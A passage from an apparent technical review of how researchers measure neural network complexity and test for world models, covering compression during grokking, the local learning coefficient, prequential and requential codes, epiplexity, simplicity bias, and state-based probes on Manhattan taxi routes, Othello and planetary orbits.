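The most direct measure is the file size of the compressed weights. This fails on raw weights because much of their content is noise from random initialization and the randomness of training, and noise doesn't compress. When DeMoss and colleagues ran a standard compression program on raw weights, the size of the compressed file barely changed during training.

They therefore threw away detail that the network could do without, using a procedure based on its loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce:

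1. Replace each matrix of weights with a simpler approximation that keeps only its strongest components.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Reject the result if the loss differs from the original network's by more than a tolerance, ε.
4. Otherwise compress the result and record its size.

The method searches over the number of components and the step size for the smallest file that passes. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

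DeMoss and colleagues applied the procedure to small transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 from 20% or 30% of the table. They trained some networks with regularisation, meaning penalties and added noise that discourage large or finely detailed weights. The measured complexity of these networks rose while they memorised the training examples, then fell as they began to get the other answers right. Networks without regularisation memorised the examples, stayed complex and never generalised. The main results used a tolerance of 1, which is fairly generous given that blind guessing among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7. However, the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

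Compressed size can register a change that accuracy on the training examples can't, but the measure is only as good as the compression. A cruder version that only rounded the weights gave sizes about twice as large, and it missed the rise and fall in some of the networks. Even the better version stayed a long way from the rule. DeMoss and colleagues put their sizes into a bound which holds with probability 1 − δ for a network trained on *n* examples:

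test error ≤ training error + √[ (K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2*n* ]

With about 2,550 training examples, K must be below roughly 5,100 bits for the bound to rule anything out. None of the networks gave an informative bound, although a 376-bit program does the whole task.

Compression may not cause grokking, although DeMoss and colleagues suggested that it is the central mechanism. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracks when compression happens using effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. By step 4,000 it had reduced the initial weights to 2% of their size, and this alone brought the effective rank down to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network grokked. In the transformers that grokked, a second, sharper drop followed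 the onset of generalisation. From step 4,000 onwards, their effective rank fell by about 60%, compared with only 15–23% in the seven transformers that never grokked. This kind of compression clearly accompanies generalisation, but it seems to come too late to trigger it.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) finds the opposite order for a different quantity, the overall size of the weights. In all 14 runs with a real delay before generalisation, the weights shrank throughout the delay, and the runs in which they shrank faster generalised sooner. The two results may not conflict, because weight decay shrinks the weights regardless of what the network is learning, and small weights are only one way for a network to be simple. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) used a third measure, roughly a count of the different linear functions that a network pieces together.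 This count fell between memorisation and generalisation, but on one task, which involved comparing bit strings, it then rose for a while before falling further. It is fair to say that complexity falls when networks grok, but these results don't establish exactly when.

### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to ask how precisely one must specify the weights. If a network works equally well after large changes to many of its weights, a rough description of them is enough.

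*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a measure based on this idea. Take all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss is at most ε higher than its own, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε gets smaller, the volume shrinks approximately as a power of it:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a lower λ means a simpler network.

Suppose a network has only two weights. If the loss rises in every direction, like the sides of a bowl, the acceptable settings fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, the acceptable settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Each halving of the tolerance requires λ more bits of precision. At a tolerance of 1/256, or eight halvings, that comes to about 8 bits for the bowl and 4 for the strip.

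Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected this geometry to description length. They proved that for *n* examples there is a two-part code whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ log *n*. In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters and no redundancy, λ is *d*/2, so the excess is (*d*/2) log *n*, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. Parameters in a network are often redundant, so λ can be far below *d*/2, in which case half the parameter count overstates the network's complexity.

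They then compared λ with a cruder measure in Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This measure was how finely the weights had to be rounded to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over much of training, the required fineness increased almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

Both measures rose during training, so these language models were becoming more complex, with no late drop like the one in grokking. This is unsurprising, because a language model can keep learning new facts for as long as it trains, whereas a network learning modular addition has only one rule to find.

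Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. Researchers instead move the weights randomly around their trained values, with a pull back toward those values, and estimate λ from the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to settings such as the strength of this pull, and probably differ from the true values, which are unknown for large transformers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating the volume itself rather than the rate at which it shrinks. This takes fewer samples and makes it easier to compare networks that generalise well with ones that don't.

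The code behind λ gives the shortest descriptions to functions that the network's architecture can express in many ways. Description length therefore depends on the architecture, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so a function that is simple for one architecture may not be simple for another.

The choice of code for the weights causes a similar problem, since any two-part code builds in an assumption about which weights are likely. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) partly addresses this by proving that asymptotically optimal codes exist for one class of transformers. This limits how much an arbitrary choice of code can lengthen the description in the long run, but it doesn't remove the constant.

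### Codes based on how fast a network learns

Prequential coding sends the data without describing the network's weights. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first training example using the network's predictions, which takes log₂(1/*p*) bits if the network gave that example a probability of *p*. Both then train their networks on the example in exactly the same way and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has all the data and the same trained network as the sender. The total number of bits is the area under the training loss curve, so networks that learn faster produce shorter codes.

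Suppose a learner sees the entries of the table for addition modulo 113 in random order and learns the rule after a fifth of them. The first 2,554 answers take 6.8 bits each to encode and the rest take almost none, so the total is about 17,400 bits. A learner that only memorises needs 6.8 bits for every new answer, or 87,000 bits in total.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this method to show that networks with very many parameters can compress their data well. Codes that described the weights explicitly had either failed to compress the data or done so only with networks that predicted worse.

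The drawback is that the code length includes the bits needed to encode randomness in the data. A network trained on a stream of coin flips would have a very long code despite learning nothing. The usual correction is to subtract the number of bits the data would take under the final network, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues point out that this correction isn't rigorous, because both quantities are only upper bounds on the true values, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

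Requential coding, the method of Qiu and colleagues, removes the unpredictable part in another way. It encodes a "student" network that trains on examples it generates itself, while a "teacher" network, usually one training on real data, picks which of the student's examples to use. The code only has to record the teacher's picks. If student and teacher agree completely, the first example will always do, and the pick costs almost nothing. If the teacher considers an example 1,000 times as likely as the student does, the student may have to generate something like 1,000 examples before a suitable one turns up, and recording which it was takes about 10 bits. Over the whole of training, the length is approximately

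Σ KL(*Q*ₜ ‖ *P*ₜ)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far the student's predictions *P*ₜ at step *t* are from the teacher's predictions *Q*ₜ.

These codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones. For language models whose size is well matched to their training data, they take about 1 bit per parameter, whereas the best rounding methods need about 4 to avoid losing much performance. Qiu and colleagues also found that among models with the same loss, the larger ones compress to much smaller sizes, so ranking those models' simplicity by parameter count would reverse the correct order.

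A requential code can only get longer, because it records everything the student took in during training and each step adds to it. This is a weakness for studying grokking, since the code's length would still include the memorised answers long after the network had found the rule and stopped using them. Compressing the final weights is a cruder measure, but the compressed size can fall as the network becomes simpler.

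### Epiplexity and the cost of computation

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program takes to run. A real learner has limited time, and Finzi and colleagues argue that this changes what there is to learn. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they take the program *P* with the lowest expected two-part total:

|*P*| + E[ log₂ 1/P(*X*) ]

The length of that program, |*P*|, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second term measures the part that looks random to such an observer. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a lot of randomness, and a string of alternating 0s and 1s has very little of either.

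Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The results differed between rules, although the rules are equally short. The models learned Rule 15 quickly and then had nothing left to learn. On Rule 30 they made no progress, so the data was effectively random for them. On Rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

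In another experiment with Rule 54, some models could write out the intermediate rows before the final one. With little computing power, they did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain threshold, they suddenly did better and their description length dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. The models that had to predict the final row directly couldn't do this. They appear to have learned about the patterns that travel along the row and what happens when these collide, which takes much longer to write down.

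This seriously complicates the use of shortness as a standard for world models. If a system lacks the compute to run the short law, the best model available to it may be a longer one that describes regularities in the law's consequences. In a related case, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first makes the task harder, because the network has to work out the moves from the final position. This order gave a higher epiplexity, meaning that the networks absorbed more structure, which they could reuse in other tasks. After fine-tuning, they were as good as the other networks at chess puzzles and considerably better at judging which side had the advantage.

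Epiplexity is a property of a dataset and a computing budget, not of a particular trained network. Finzi and colleagues estimate it with prequential or requential codes, searching over network sizes and training settings for the shortest total description length. They stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure it measures is useful for any given task.

### The bias towards simple functions

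*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) examines why networks so often learn a function that generalises when so many functions fit the training data. It uses functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They scored a function's complexity, K, by how well a standard compression method shrank its list of 128 answers.

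Random networks produced simple functions far more often than complex ones, with the probability of each function roughly proportional to 2^−K, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function of any level of complexity. This result is sensitive to the exponent. If the probability were proportional to 2^−0.9K, functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

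Many researchers had suggested that a bias of this kind explains generalisation, but they had no good way to vary it and observe the effect. Mingard and colleagues varied it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which weakens the bias in networks with a certain type of unit. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Even the weakly biased networks favoured the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about 10²⁵, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the number of complex functions.

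The bias toward simplicity is present before training begins. Mingard and colleagues combined the frequencies from random weights with the likelihood of fitting the data, and this predicted fairly well the complexity of the functions that training would find. So, at least in these networks, ordinary training mostly preserves the bias and adds comparatively little to it.

Small fully connected networks are very different from modern language models. The researchers saw similar patterns on two standard image datasets, but the networks involved were too large for the full calculation. They present their result as explaining why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others, and they expect other biases arising during training to matter a great deal in systems such as GPT-4. They also couldn't strengthen the bias beyond its usual level to see whether that would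 help or hurt.

A preference for simple functions can also favour the wrong ones. The network that took rulers as a sign of skin cancer had found a feature that is easier to detect than malignancy. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat this as a consequence of the two-part code. For *N* examples, the expected total is, apart from a constant,

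L(*p*) + *N* × (average extra bits per example from using *p* in place of the true probabilities)

The number of bits needed to describe a given model is fixed, while the number needed to encode the data using that model grows with the number of examples, *N*. A crude shortcut with a short description therefore gives the smaller total when there are few examples, but a more accurate model with a longer description does so once there are enough. Suppose the right model takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut and saves a tenth of a bit per example. A learner that minimises the total will then use the shortcut until it has seen 10,000 examples.

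On this account, more data can sometimes make a network generalise worse. Images may also contain complicated cues to their source, which can improve predictions on familiar data but fail elsewhere. With enough examples, the improvement in prediction outweighs the extra description length of these cues too. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits that the network had to sort into large and small. The digits' colours served as the simple shortcut, and a set of small watermarks, which the network would have to memorise, served as the complex one. As the amount of data increased, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

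A further limit, which matters more for world models, is that Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a function's answers, not of the process that produces them. By this measure, the two tic-tac-toe programs, the grid and the lookup table, are equally simple.

### The world model's share of the total

Measures based on the weights do respond to what is inside a network, but they give a single figure that combines the input processing, the memorised facts, the world model (if there is one), and whatever turns the result into an output. This hardly matters with modular addition, because the network does so little else. A fall in the total is then good evidence that a more compact method has replaced the memorised answers, though identifying that method takes circuit analysis.

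A language model's total description length can be a poor measure of how simple its world model is. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews evidence that compact general mechanisms exist alongside memorised facts and shallow heuristics within the same model. A network with a compact world model could therefore have a huge total description length because it also stores many memorised facts, such as telephone numbers. Two networks could also have the same total even though one's comes mostly from facts and the other's from a sprawling set of rules about how the world changes.

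A low total description length limits how long the world model can be, but the limit is usually too high to be useful. At 1 bit per parameter, a language model with a billion parameters takes up a billion bits, which is very small for a network of its size. The half-million-row tic-tac-toe table needs about 14 bits per row to record nine squares that can each be empty, X or O. That is roughly 8 million bits in all, so the network could hold more than a hundred such tables.

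A narrower approach measures the description length of a probe instead of the whole network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit a property, such as a word's part of speech, to someone who already has the network's activations, including the bits for the probe itself. The code is longer if extracting the property takes a complex probe, so its length reflects how accessible the property is as well as whether it is present. But the measure would give the same good score to any network whose activations contain an easily readable tic-tac-toe board, regardless of how the network computes that board.

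## Whether a model treats equivalent situations as the same

The tic-tac-toe lookup table is long because it has a separate row for every way of reaching the same position. Description length includes this redundancy in its total but doesn't measure it separately. Researchers can test for it directly by checking whether a model responds the same way to two histories that lead to the same situation.

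### The smallest adequate set of states

Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations can follow both. In tic-tac-toe, for example, X might take the centre and then a corner in one game, and the same corner and then the centre in another. If O's move in between is the same, the two games are equivalent.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, which dates from the 1950s, covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories in such a world are equivalent if they allow exactly the same futures. The smallest set of states that gets every case right has one state for each group of equivalent histories. A model with fewer states would have to use the same state for two histories that aren't equivalent. Some continuation would be legal after one and illegal after the other, so the model would be wrong about one of them. If a model had more states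 than groups, some of its states would be duplicates.

The grouping depends on what counts as a future. If only legal moves count, all finished games of tic-tac-toe belong in one group, whoever won, because no moves remain. Tracking the winner as well requires more states.

For random processes, the probabilities of the futures matter too. Suppose a machine prints H or T. After an H it prints another H 90% of the time, and after a T it prints H half the time. Any sequence can follow any history, so by the Myhill-Nerode criterion the machine has a single state. Researchers who study random processes instead group histories that give every future the same probability, and they call these groups causal states. This machine has two causal states, one for histories ending in H and one for histories ending in T.

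Causal states are the smallest summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) defines a belief state as any representation of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. The full history meets this definition, so a network could have belief states and still represent each position in a hundred different ways.

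A model can go wrong by merging several states into one or by splitting one state into several. Merging causes errors, although they may not appear until many moves later. Splitting doesn't necessarily cause errors, as the lookup table shows, but the model has to learn or store the same information separately for each copy.

### The compression and distinction tests

Checking whether a model's next moves are legal is a poor test of whether it has the right states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Most positions allow the same next moves, and telling them apart can take a long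 sequence of moves.

They therefore test longer continuations in two ways. The compression test detects splitting:

1. Pick a state and two different histories that lead to it.
2. Have the model generate 30 continuations of the first history, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%.
3. Check that it also gives each of those moves a probability above 1% after the second history.

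A pair scores zero if even one continuation fails the check, which is a strict standard. If each of the 30 continuations had a 2.3% chance of failing, about half of all pairs would score zero, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5.

The distinction test detects when a model merges different states. It takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model separates in this way that are in fact legal after the first history but not after the second.

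Both tests examine only a model's outputs, so the lookup table would pass them perfectly.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi's origin and destination, followed by its moves ("north", "southwest" and so on). A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

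They trained one network on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks. Almost all of the networks' top predictions were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The new tests gave much lower scores:

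| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost never confused different states, but it failed half of the compression tests. It passed them all when the researchers compared only the next move. The amount of training data can't fully explain its advantage over the other two networks, because the second was trained on over ten times as many routes as the first and did no better.

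Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations, then used an algorithm to reconstruct the map those routes implied. The algorithm drew real streets where it could and added a nonexistent one only when a route included an illegal move. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that passed over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's errors were more than occasional mistakes.

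Detours also caused errors. The shortest-route network normally completed 99% of its trips without an illegal move, but this fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, and to zero when they replaced half. The random-walk network did far better, completing 97% of trips with half its moves replaced and 74% with three-quarters replaced.

Later work has overturned the study's conclusion about the random-walk network. Part of the problem was too little training. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Its compression score was 0.65, and it completed 85% of trips even when three-quarters of its moves were replaced. They then trained another network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move, which raised these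 figures to 0.71 and 95%.

The extra objective also reduced the effective rank of the network's final activations from 160 to 53. But a low rank doesn't mean that equivalent histories share a state, since a network that learned to predict several moves ahead had a rank of 58 and a compression score of only 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that predicting several moves ahead did improve compression on shortest routes.

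Beckmann and colleagues found a more basic problem with the compression test. They examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the original random-walk network's activations represented the taxi as being at the correct shared intersection after both histories. The network was therefore not representing one intersection as two, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

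Many of these rides leave the taxi far from its goal after many moves, which is very rare in the training data. The network's signal for the current position then weakens, and the signal for a different intersection can override it. When the researchers kept the histories the same but moved the goal further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, though the activations still gave the right shared intersection 99.8% of the time. Strengthening the position signal throughout raised the original score from 0.52 to 0.69.

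This also explains why adding random errors to correct routes was a misleading comparison. The network's illegal moves are far from random, because they would often be legal at a different intersection that the network treats as the current one.

The original conclusion still seems right for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy from those networks' activations, compared with 99.6% from the random-walk network's.

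### The inductive bias probe

If a model uses the same state for two histories, then something it learns about one should carry over to the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea, which they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some functions over others when the data leave several open. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one retrains the network:

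1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 histories, each with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Record the network's predictions for other histories.
4. Repeat from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the predictions. R-IB measures whether they respect state, and D-IB measures whether they distinguish states:

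R-IB = Pr(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − Pr(same prediction | different states)

Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect learner would score only about 0.5 on this version of D-IB. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every history the same label would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. The lookup table would score poorly on R-IB because changing one row doesn't affect the others. A more general version of the probe handles continuous states, such as the positions of planets.

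The simplest test case is a marker that starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put at each step. It can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5. The marker is at position 2 after "right" and also after "right, right, left", so a network whose outputs depend only on the marker's position should give both histories the same label.

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three next moves, but they are different states. Two moves in either direction are legal from position 3, but two moves left are illegal from position 2 and two moves right are illegal from position 4. A network that only had to list the legal next moves could group these three positions together, which would lower its D-IB.

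Such a network would still have to determine when the marker reaches an end. A recurrent network reads one move at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, so it needs to keep track of the position. A transformer can look back at all the earlier moves and recompute the position at each step, so its final activations need to contain only the legal next moves. Teoh and colleagues make the related argument that transformers have no built-in incentive to compress the past.

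Vafa and colleagues trained a basic recurrent network (RNN), a more elaborate one (LSTM), a transformer, and two versions of Mamba, a newer design that, like recurrent networks, carries a fixed-size state. For comparison, they fine-tuned untrained networks of each kind on the same labels.

| Five-position line | R-IB, trained | R-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
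| RNN | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Every trained network's top prediction was always legal, but this was easy because staying put is legal everywhere. Training improved R-IB in all five designs. The transformer had the lowest scores after training and was the only one whose D-IB fell, which fits the idea that it has less need to store the position.

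To see whether the networks were grouping positions by their legal next moves, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of positions that allow the same next moves and pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.63 on the first kind and 0.71 on the second, and Mamba scored 0.76 and 0.93. All five networks were worse at distinguishing positions with the same next moves.

However, the line can't show whether the network groups positions by their next moves, because positions with the same next moves are also closer together (1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs). A network that merely treated neighbouring positions as similar would produce the same kind of gap.

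### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it was not simply recalling games.

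A small neural network could read the Othello board from the model's activations, but linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes did poorly because they looked for black and white discs, while the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. This representation is also more unified, because the same rules then apply to both players.

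Both teams changed the network's moves by editing its activations. When Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of one disc in the activations, the network's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.10 moves on average, compared with 2.7 without the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board could be read linearly even from a network with one layer.

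The random-game network also did very well on the 2024 tests, scoring 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall. A network trained on human tournament games scored 0.00 and 0.27. Vafa and colleagues note that random data also gave the best results in Manhattan. But the tournament network had seen only about 112,000 games, less than 1% as many as the random-game network, so the gap in scores could be due to the kind of data, the amount, or both.

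None of this shows how the network works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many rules that each deal with a small part of the board. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Some neurons detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in three of the layers detected about three-quarters of them almost perfectly.

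Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, moves outside the central squares that were legal because of that pattern lost at least 99% of their probability in 7.7% of cases. This happened in only 0.8% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same answer.

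Hundreds of local rules may be how a network of this kind carries out one general rule. A computer program can loop over the board, applying one instruction to each square in turn. The network has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves, so it has to do many of these checks in parallel. One commenter on the 2024 report argues that a single algorithm would then look like a mass of unrelated checks, and that what matters is whether a short description generates them all. A short description does generate the 1,036 patterns, which all consist of an empty square, then one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line, then one of the player's own. It is less clear whether the network's rules for updating the board are equally regular. The report's best guess is that they are independent heuristics.

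The network makes at least some of its decisions without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may use simpler methods that work when few squares are empty. Editing its internal representation of the board still changes its moves in these late positions, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler methods.

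The inductive bias probe gives less favourable results. Vafa and colleagues trained five of their own networks on Othello, and each network's top predictions were legal more than 99% of the time.

| Othello | R-IB, trained | R-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
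| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Training on Othello lowered every network's D-IB, so all of them became more likely to give different boards the same label. This was especially common for boards with the same legal moves, where the trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46, compared with 0.62 for other pairs. Networks fine-tuned to write out the whole board often made mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones.

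*MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes the rule that determines which moves are legal on a board from the rule that determines the next board after a move. Grouping boards by their legal moves keeps enough information to apply the first rule but not the second, because two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later.

These findings are compatible because they concern different things. Linear probes show that the board is represented in the activations, and editing that representation shows that the network uses it. The circuit studies describe the many small steps that compute the board and turn it into moves. The inductive bias probe measures what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. The network was trained to predict legal moves, so these may be easier to reuse in a new task than the full board. The standards also differ, since a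 probe that is right about 99.6% of squares would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent.

The Manhattan network shows that a model can group states by their legal moves and still distinguish them. Beckmann and colleagues sorted its intersections into 104 groups with the same legal moves, and 91% of the intersections had representations closest to their own group's average. Yet almost every intersection could still be identified individually. The grouping helps because confusing two intersections in the same group still produces a legal move. A smaller network that they tracked during training learned these groups first and then began to separate the intersections within them. If Othello networks arrange boards similarly, brief fine-tuning could easily give neighbouring boards the same label, even though the network distinguishes them.

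### What the probe scores depend on

All these tests need someone to supply the true states. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which rules out the most interesting scientific uses, where nobody knows the states in advance, but matters less in a board game. The inductive bias probe uses only which histories share a state, so a network can label discs as black and white or as mine and yours without affecting the result. But a tester who supplied more states than necessary would penalise a network for merging the duplicates.

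On Othello, the untrained transformer matched the trained one on R-IB and beat it on D-IB. But when both were fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%. Training had clearly taught the transformer something about the board that the probe scores didn't reflect.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores transfer better to three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but they print the correlations without signs. Their summary score is R-IB / (1 − D-IB). Calculated from the published figures for all ten networks, its correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher scores transferred worse. The untrained RNN is an extreme case, with by far the highest score, but the correlations are still about −0.6 or −0.7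 among the five trained networks alone. There are too few networks to show that a good score is harmful, but these results remove the main evidence that a higher score predicts better transfer.

Fine-tuning can also change what it is meant to measure. The trained transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.86 with 10 labelled examples to 0.58 with 500, while its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. A network given few examples tends to label everything the same, and one given many can start to fit individual histories. The fall in R-IB still supports Vafa and colleagues' main claim, because a learner whose predictions depended only on the board would have a perfect R-IB however many examples it saw. But how far R-IB falls short of perfect depends heavily on how much fine-tuning the network receives.

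## One law or many: models trained on planetary orbits

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This already compressed the data a great deal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. The first draws smooth curves through its recorded longitudes and latitudes. The second, Kepler's, derives both from Mars's ellipse and the Earth's motion.

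Kepler's rule relating periods to distances has one constant for all the Sun's planets, but his laws give no way to calculate it for another star. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does. The force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, a distance *r* apart, is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is the same everywhere. It follows that a planet as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun would take half a year to go round if the star were four times as heavy. The same law covers falling stones, tides, and comets that pass the Sun once and never return. But for a lone planet on an ellipse, Kepler's laws predict positions as well as Newton's do, so accurate predictions can't reveal which of the two a system uses.

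### Ten million solar systems

In the 2025 paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and ignored the planets' pull on one another. The heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Each sequence listed the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals, every week in half of the sequences and every six months in the rest. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

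The network's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of a program that always predicted no movement. Its predictions also had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. This is weaker evidence of accuracy because, judging by the published errors, the no-movement program would score at least 0.998.

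### The continuous inductive bias probe

R-IB and D-IB require states that either match or don't. The states of orbits vary continuously, so the orbit version of the probe tests whether the network treats two moments as similar when their states are similar. Six numbers describe the state: the masses of the star and planet, and two coordinates each for the planet's position and velocity relative to the star.

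The researchers fine-tuned the network 100 times on 100 labelled examples, as they did for Othello, but with a different kind of label. Instead of giving each state a random 0 or 1, they combined its six numbers into one, using random weights that changed each time. (They drew 50 sets of weights for each task and kept the one that best preserved the distances between states.)

Let *m*_D(*x*) be the prediction for input *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The score for a pair of inputs is

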